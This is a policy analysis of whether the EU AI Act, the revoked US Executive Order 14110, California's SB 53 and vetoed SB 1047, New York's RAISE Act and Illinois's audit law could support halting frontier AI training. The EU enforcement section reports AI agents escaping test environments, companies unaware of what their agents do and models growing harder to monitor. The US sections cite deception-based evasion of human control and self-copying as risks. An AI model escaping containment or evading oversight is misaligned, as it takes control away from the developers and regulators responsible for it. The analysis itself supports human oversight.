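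Pistillo is more persuaded by an argument from Recital 97, which says that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, so a company whose engineers use an internal coding agent built on its own model has arguably placed that model on the market. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

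This second argument has weak points too. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that affect no third parties. It is unclear what "in the Union" means for a system that runs in the United States. Giving staff in a European office access might be enough to bring the system under the Act, but a company could withhold that access.

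Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets the limits of this exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research, done in controlled conditions and in quantities under one tonne a year, from research aimed at products. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to study how AI systems fail, but a frontier company would struggle to claim it for a model that helps build its next product.

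The dispute has limited bearing on a halt, because even Pistillo's broad reading brings a model under the Act only when the company starts to use it. He accepts that research and development before then arguably falls outside the Act. If he is right, the Commission could question a developer about a powerful internal model, test the model and perhaps limit its use, but could not stop the training that produced it.

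The Commission hasn't settled whether the rules cover internal use. In September 2026, it told MLex only that internal use might be covered and that it would assess each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. A month later, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a different position from a Commission official, who said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the rules would cover the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 but not a training run without such an incident.

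### If a provider leaves the EU market

If the company with a turnover of €20 billion withdrew all its models from the EU and kept training in the United States, it would already have done everything that a restriction, withdrawal or recall could require. The Commission would also have no clear basis for demanding information about the company's new training run, because the company would have no plan to release its next model in the EU.

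The company would remain liable for earlier infringements. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which reproduces the 2026 regulation. The fine would be hard to collect if the company had no assets in Europe, because courts rarely enforce another country's fines.

Withdrawing from the EU completely would be expensive, and the company may not need to. It could keep selling its older models there while it trained a new one for release elsewhere. The Commission would keep its powers over the older models, but it would have none over the new one until the company released it in the EU or, on the broader reading, started to use it there. Some companies already release products later in Europe than elsewhere, so a later release would hardly look like defiance.

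### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw the process firsthand, but Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. One set of requests covered training data, and a second covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

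The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, as Mondaq explains. Article 91 doesn't make that distinction for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for not answering, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the title.

In October, the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents became public. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, summarising a Euronews report. On 6 November, the office sent both companies more questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases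 from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen has said that formal investigations are possible. By early December 2026, there had been no public report of an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures under Article 93 or a fine on a model provider.

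Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, including their use of compute, which would help enforce a halt to training as well.

The AI Office would need more people to do this. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office. Mätzler says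 it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

A staff of 36 can send letters to dozens of companies but could not evaluate ten frontier models in the same two weeks. A halt might require this, because under Article 93 the Commission must evaluate each model before it can demand mitigation.

### What these powers contribute to the six requirements

The third requirement is legal power to stop training. Under Articles 88 to 94, the Commission's power to do this is doubtful for a released model and weaker still for a new one. The Commission would also have to make a separate case against each company, because nothing in these articles provides for a general order to all developers. The articles do name the Commission as the authority and let it impose substantial penalties, and in an emergency it may be able to take a model off the EU market within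 days.

The powers are more useful for the first requirement, a current list of training runs. The Commission can ask a provider for the dates and hardware that the notification leaves out, and whistleblowers may tell it about undeclared runs. It would have to keep asking, because the answers go out of date. The same questions could produce a partial list of chips for the second requirement, covering the clusters that known providers use. A full register would need information from cloud companies and data centre owners, but the Commission cannot demand it from them under these articles.

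The Commission's powers don't help meet the fourth requirement, cutting off compute, because they apply to the provider. The Commission can't use them to make a cloud company disconnect a customer or an electricity supplier switch off a site.

They help a little more with the fifth, checking that a stop holds. With access to a model's parameters, evaluators could compare copies taken a month apart to see whether the company had continued to train it. The comparison would not show whether the company was training a second model on another cluster. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot the company has built on its own model. The inspection must concern that system, and EU officials cannot carry one out in the United States without American consent.

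The sixth requirement, reaching abroad, depends on how much a company wants to sell in Europe. A foreign provider that wants to sell there has reason to answer questions and might agree to a pause. To reach companies that don't, the EU would need other governments' help. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has said Brussels is seeking international AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

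## Training-run and cluster reports under US Executive Order 14110

The EU's duty to notify doesn't require developers to tell the European Commission where their chips are or when a run will start. The United States set out to collect both kinds of information in October 2023, when President Biden, in Executive Order 14110, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on large training runs, including planned ones, and on large computing clusters. Commerce surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September. The system was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

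### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

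The order also set compute thresholds that applied until Commerce chose its own. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A university laboratory could cross the biological threshold, since a hundred chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^23 operations in about 29 days.

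Developers had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and how they protected it from sabotage and intrusion. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they secured them. In a halt, officials would need to know who had copies of the weights.

The last item covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. These results could help a government decide whether to order a halt, but they are little help in carrying one out.

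Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations even if they did not plan to release the model. The EU's duty depends on plans to release the model, but it starts at a tenth of that compute, so a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could require notifying the EU and not the US government.

The order was less clear about when the duty to report a planned run began. Section 4.2(a) covered planned activities, but the interim threshold in section 4.2(b) applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could have argued that an unfinished model hadn't met the threshold. That reading would have made the reference to planned activities almost pointless, and Commerce later drafted a rule that excluded it.

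### The cluster threshold

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company would have had to report its clusters even if it trained no models of its own.

The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between them. Two machines counted as connected if the link ran through other machines in the cluster. The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. With chips that each have a peak of 10^15 operations per second, that means:

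10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At 40% of their peak, these chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order therefore required a report on any site that could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

The cluster threshold missed sites that could do the same work more slowly. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier examples has a peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the threshold, yet it can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 145 days. Its owner wouldn't have had to report it, even though the developer would have had to report the run. A developer could more easily hide a run on a cluster of this size, because officials would have no record of the site to check. The government would have needed a threshold of 2 × 10^19 operations per second to include every cluster that could finish such a run in 145 days.

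The phrase "single datacenter" left another gap. If a company put 60,000 chips in each of two neighbouring data centres and linked them for one training run, neither site would reach the threshold, although together they would exceed it by a fifth.

The order also didn't specify how to measure a chip's maximum speed. Manufacturers quote several speeds for the same chip, depending on the numerical precision and on whether they count sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. The owner of a cluster near the threshold could choose a figure that kept it below. Clusters with faster chips needed fewer of them to reach the threshold. At 5 × 10^15 operations per second each, 20,000 chips would be enough to trigger a report.

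### Why a defence production law came into it

An executive order directs federal agencies, but a president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the reports in section 4.2(a), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's main powers, which let the president make companies prioritise government contracts and use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production of goods needed for national defence. The order's provisions on foreign customers of cloud companies relied on emergency economic powers.

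Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as Commerce reads it in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the president can require reports and records from "any person", inspect their premises and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. The power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order delegated it to Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS routinely uses it to survey companies about matters such as production, employment and supply chains.

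Section 705 is in one respect a better basis for preparing a halt than the EU AI Act, because it lets the president question the cloud company, the owner of the building and the electricity supplier as well as the developer.

Critics object to using the DPA because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, and safety tests on a commercial chatbot seem far from that purpose. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that Biden relied on a Cold War-era law for rules on AI testing and reporting. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the Act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. His main concern is subsidies, but requiring reports on AI models also depends on a broad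 reading of "national defence".

Commerce replied that AI models are becoming part of the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use them, so the government needs to know which companies can produce the most capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for military use. It also needs to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The DPA defines national defence to include homeland security, which supports this last argument.

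Commerce's reply is most convincing for the information that would be most useful in a halt. Asking which companies are training large models, and on what hardware, is close to an ordinary study of industrial capacity. Asking for test results every quarter looks more like supervising a product, although section 705 allows the president to require reports and doesn't limit him to occasional surveys. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

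Commerce's stated reasons for its rule would also make it harder for the government to use the reports to prepare a halt. Commerce justified the rule mainly by the need to make models available to the defence industry, and said the information would help it decide whether to "stimulate development" of them. A company could object that collecting the same information to stop development has the opposite purpose. The government's best answer would be that a model that could help an enemy attack the country is itself a matter of national defence. It would probably want evidence from red-team tests to support that.

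### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce proposed replacing its one-off survey with regular reports. A "covered U.S. person" would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Covered persons included American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary would apparently not be covered, so an American company might avoid reporting an overseas cluster by having one own it.

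The notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each covered the next six months. A run planned at least three months in advance would therefore appear in at least one notice before it began. A run planned later than that could begin before any notice listed it. The table shows this weakness for runs of 10^26 operations on the two clusters used earlier.

| Decision | Start of training | End of training | First notice due |
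|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 April | 1 September | 15 September on 200,000 chips; late January on 20,000 | 15 April, 139 days before the start |
| 16 April | 16 April | 8 September, on 20,000 chips | 15 July, with 55 days left |
| 16 April | 16 April | 30 April, on 200,000 chips | 15 July, 76 days after the end |

The first row is the most realistic for a frontier run, because these runs take so much planning. In that case, the government would hear about the run much earlier than the two-week EU deadline requires. But a company that already had an idle cluster and a tested design could move faster, and the EU deadline would then be stricter.

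Companies would first email a notice that only had to identify the planned activity. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and another seven to clarify anything unclear. One round of each adds up to 51 days, not counting the time officials took to read the answers. That is acceptable for a run announced in April and due to start in September, but a run on 100,000 chips that began on the day of the notice would finish a day before the first answers were due.

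The bureau had to ask about training, weights, test results and other matters of safety or national security. The required topics did not include a cluster's location, which is odd because the executive order specifically required it. Officials could add the question, because the list was a minimum.

Commerce also asked for comments on a new definition of a cluster, which dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The two neighbouring sites with 60,000 chips each would count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would no longer count, however many chips it had. The proposal would also require owners to measure maximum speed without sparsity, which removed one way of choosing a convenient figure, but it still didn't specify the numerical precision.

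The rule's wording may not have covered older clusters. It applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, while the order had also covered possessing one. A cloud company that already owned a large cluster and didn't expand it could say it had nothing to report. The bureau's explanation of the rule suggests it meant to include existing clusters, but a company would be entitled to rely on the rule's text.

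The proposed rule defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are forms of post-training. It didn't specify whether a company should add the compute used in these later stages to the compute used in pre-training. If a developer spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on post-training, it would cross the threshold if the two were added together, but not if they were treated as separate runs. The European Commission's guidelines count both. The American proposal did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so companies couldn't halve their totals by counting the pair as one.

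Commerce left biological models for a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the other thresholds, and said that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It also estimated that reporting would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

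### What Commerce collected, and what remains

The bureau sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Answering was compulsory, and the questions covered the information required by section 4.2(a). But the bureau sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, so it may have missed cloud companies that only owned clusters, as well as developers the bureau hadn't identified.

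Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from disclosing companies' reports unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. Companies therefore have less reason to fear that a competitor will learn their plans, but the rule would complicate an international halt, because the president would have to make that determination before sharing the reports with foreign inspectors.

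Comments on the permanent rule closed on 11 October 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 just over three months later, on his first day back in office, along with many other Biden orders. The revocation ended the instruction to collect AI reports, but it didn't repeal the DPA or the older order that delegates section 705 to Commerce. The bureau still uses the DPA for other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the bureau would survey about 500 organisations on obstacles to additive manufacturing (3D printing).

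Commerce could therefore send AI developers a new survey without a new law, as long as the DPA remains in force. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that don't expire, and section 705 is not among them. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. If the quarterly rule had been in force, the 15 October notices would have been due during the lapse, and companies could have argued that they didn't have to send them.

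Congress has since renewed the DPA for months at a time. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law, lasts until 11 December 2026, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* explains. A House bill would renew the DPA until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

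President Trump's orders on AI have not restored the reports. The White House's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws. The instruction doesn't mention training runs or clusters.

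Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is closer to the old system because it concerns national security risks from frontier models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight it creates as voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order provides for access to models before release and explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements. Access shortly before release would usually come after the main training run had ended, too late for an order to stop it.

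### An early warning without a brake

Section 4.2(a) and the proposed rule covered only reporting. A company didn't need permission to train, and it could begin a run before officials had read its report. Even if red-team tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither text allowed Commerce to stop the model's development. An order to stop it would have had to rely on a different federal power.

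| Requirement | While the order was in force | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know the training runs | A survey of known developers, including their planned runs and internal models | No current federal list |
| Know where the chips are | A duty to report large clusters, with doubtful coverage of cloud companies | At best, an outdated partial record |
| Have legal power to stop | None from the reporting rules | None from the reporting rules |
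| Be able to cut off compute | Possible identification of the site and its owner, but no power to disconnect it | No current information |
| Check that the stop holds | A general DPA power to inspect premises, which the order did not call for | The same power, while the DPA lasts |
| Reach abroad | American companies, including their foreign branches | No continuing reports |

The order's biggest contribution was to require separate reports on training runs and clusters. If a developer had declared no training but owned a cluster of 100,000 chips, officials would have known where to check for undeclared training. They could also have checked whether a declared run's size and schedule were plausible given the hardware available.

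The power to inspect premises is potentially more useful than the reports for the fifth requirement, checking that a stop holds. Inspectors could visit a data centre and examine its operating records without relying on the developer's account. However, an inspection would still have to help administer or enforce the DPA, so a company might contest one whose only purpose was to enforce a halt ordered under another law.

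The old survey would be little use in a halt now. Its list of planned runs went out of date within months, and its record of clusters can't include data centres built since. A president could order a new survey immediately, but in 2023 Commerce needed 88 days to send the first one after Biden signed the executive order. If a new survey took as long, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 operations before companies received the questions.

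## California's frontier AI law and the New York and Illinois laws

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, state legislatures wrote the next American rules for frontier developers. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with very similar definitions and duties. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain failures. A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which came much closer to an off switch, but Newsom vetoed it.

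### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay under the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

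California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The proposed federal rule left open whether to add pre-training and post-training compute together. California's law doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue for leaving out the compute used to generate it, which the European Commission would count.

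A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the law applies to it before the run passes that threshold. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to compute that the company itself has used or intends to use.

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million and a training budget of $2 billion would be exempt from them. It would still have to publish a short report when it released a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the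 attorney general can't use it to fine a smaller one for ignoring these duties.

### What developers publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

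The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the risks of internal use, and how the company reviews its safety measures when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It does not have to cover how the company decides to begin or continue training.

A company could still promise in its framework to pause training if a model reached a dangerous capability. The promise would have some legal force, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. But the company can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop the promise and keep training before publishing its reasons.

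A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to give the compute used, the dates of training or the location of the chips.

The only regular report on unreleased models goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential. They could alert officials to a powerful model the public doesn't know about, but the law doesn't require the developer to list or describe each model. The duty arguably doesn't cover a model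 that is still in training and that nobody uses yet.

Suppose a company with an existing framework starts training a model on 1 March, using just over 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips. The run takes about 145 days.

| Date | Event | What the developer must send or publish |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company reserves the chips | Nothing |
| 1 March | Training begins | Nothing |
| 24 July | Training ends | Nothing |
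| August | Staff start using the model | A summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, at the next quarterly date |
| October | The company releases the model | A public transparency report |

A company new to the frontier is a partial exception. It has to publish a framework once it qualifies as a large frontier developer, so its first framework could reveal that it has started a large run, but nothing similar would reveal its second run.

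Whistleblowers may be the best source of early information under SB 53. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, so an engineer who schedules cluster jobs, and would know exactly when a run began, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

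The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

No agency can use SB 53 to stop a training run. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. Courts can issue injunctions under the law, but only to protect employees from retaliation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Definitions that meet both criteria would help with a halt, but adopting them would require a new law.

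### The shutdown bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began. A developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it first trained a covered model, according to the bill digest published by Plural Policy, a legislation tracker. The bill defined a full shutdown to include stopping the model's training as well as its operation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer would also have had to publish the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown and file them with the attorney general.

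According to CalMatters, the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* refers to whether a prospective customer intends to use the cluster for such training. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version calls these "know your customer" requirements and lists among them the ability to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model.

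These two duties would have gone much of the way towards meeting the fourth requirement, cutting off compute, because the developer and its cloud company would each have had a working shutdown procedure on the day of a halt. They would have helped less if the developer had its own data centre, since it would then have controlled both procedures. The bill also let the developer write its own shutdown conditions and did not require them to include an official's request to stop, so a developer that could shut down when asked might not have had to.

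SB 1047 had stronger enforcement than its successor. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a regulatory board. According to Pillsbury, penalties were up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If the compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

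Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

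Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that companies' voluntary safety commitments are not enforceable. On innovation, supporters pointed out that the bill would affect few companies. *Guide to SB 1047*, a favourable commentary written before the veto, calls it a light-touch bill and gives its main thresholds as $100 million of compute for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning one.

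Newsom's point about small models is a reasonable criticism of a general safety law, but a weaker argument against a shutdown capability for large models, since a government can prepare to stop the biggest runs and deal with specialised models separately. The harder disagreement is over how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts. A later California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

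SB 53 kept the published safety document, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the full shutdown requirement, the duties of cluster operators, the mandatory audits, the board and the penalties tied to compute. The dropped provisions included nearly everything that would have helped carry out a halt.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

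New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced almost the whole text. The table compares the version the legislature first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the final version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

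| | June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Developers that have at least started training one and have revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the compute cost more than $5 million | No special rule |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
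| Injunctions | Available for violations | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration | None | Required |
| Regulator can add reporting duties | No provision | Yes |

Some descriptions of New York's current law still include thresholds from June 2025. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) attributes to New York the $100 million compute test and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk. The final law has no compute-cost test and sets the catastrophic-risk threshold at 50 people, as California does.

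Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

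Even the June 2025 bill could not have stopped an ordinary training run. Its prohibition applied to deployment, which it defined as using a model or making it available to others, and it exempted training and developing the model. But the bill might have slowed the development of new models indirectly. The exemption covered work on "the frontier model" itself, so a company that used one frontier model to write code for its successor was arguably deploying the first, and a court could have barred that use.

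The final law is better in one respect, because a company training its first frontier model can now count as a large developer from the start of training if it has enough revenue. Under the June 2025 version, it didn't count as one until training had finished.

The registration duty resembles a licence in that a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to name the company, its offices in the state, its major owners and three contact people. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

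Nothing in the text of New York's law lets the office reject a complete statement because it thinks the company's next model is dangerous. The company renews the statement every two years or when the information changes, not for each training run. If it fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, after a hearing, and Wiley notes that the attorney general can also seek the larger penalties. A judge might order an unregistered company to stop developing models in New York, but the company could end the case by filing the statement.

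The office's power to write new rules is more promising for supporting a halt. It can consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. It could propose, without waiting for the legislature, that developers report each training run's planned start, expected compute and data centre. The law's examples, such as information after an incident and copies of frameworks, are expressly not a complete list, though developers might object that they are much less intrusive than these reports.

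Any such rule would apply only to models the Act covers, which are those developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company that trains in Texas and sells to New Yorkers is covered for the models it sells there, but it could argue that the state has no authority over a new model that nobody in New York has worked on.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi and colleagues explain that it uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every year from January 2027. The duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028.

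Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, also from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one for frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law has no such requirement. California only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

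As passed by the Illinois Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

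An auditor could therefore catch a company that had promised in its framework to pause and then did not. The auditor might find out late, since a cluster of 200,000 chips could complete about 25 runs of 10^26 operations between annual audits. Officials would also learn only part of what the auditor found, because the company sends them a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

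The audit also measures compliance with the Act, which doesn't limit training, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant during the largest training run in history. For enforcement, Levi and colleagues list fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and they mention no power to halt training.

### Enforcement and the federal challenge

In early December 2026, only California's law was in force of the three. Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish under it, but not the incident reports or the quarterly summaries. They would also see any lawsuit the attorney general filed. The first official accounts are due on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers' disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

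The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered including a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in the One Big Beautiful Bill but removed it before passage, as Morgan Lewis notes. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that asked for a federal reporting standard and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

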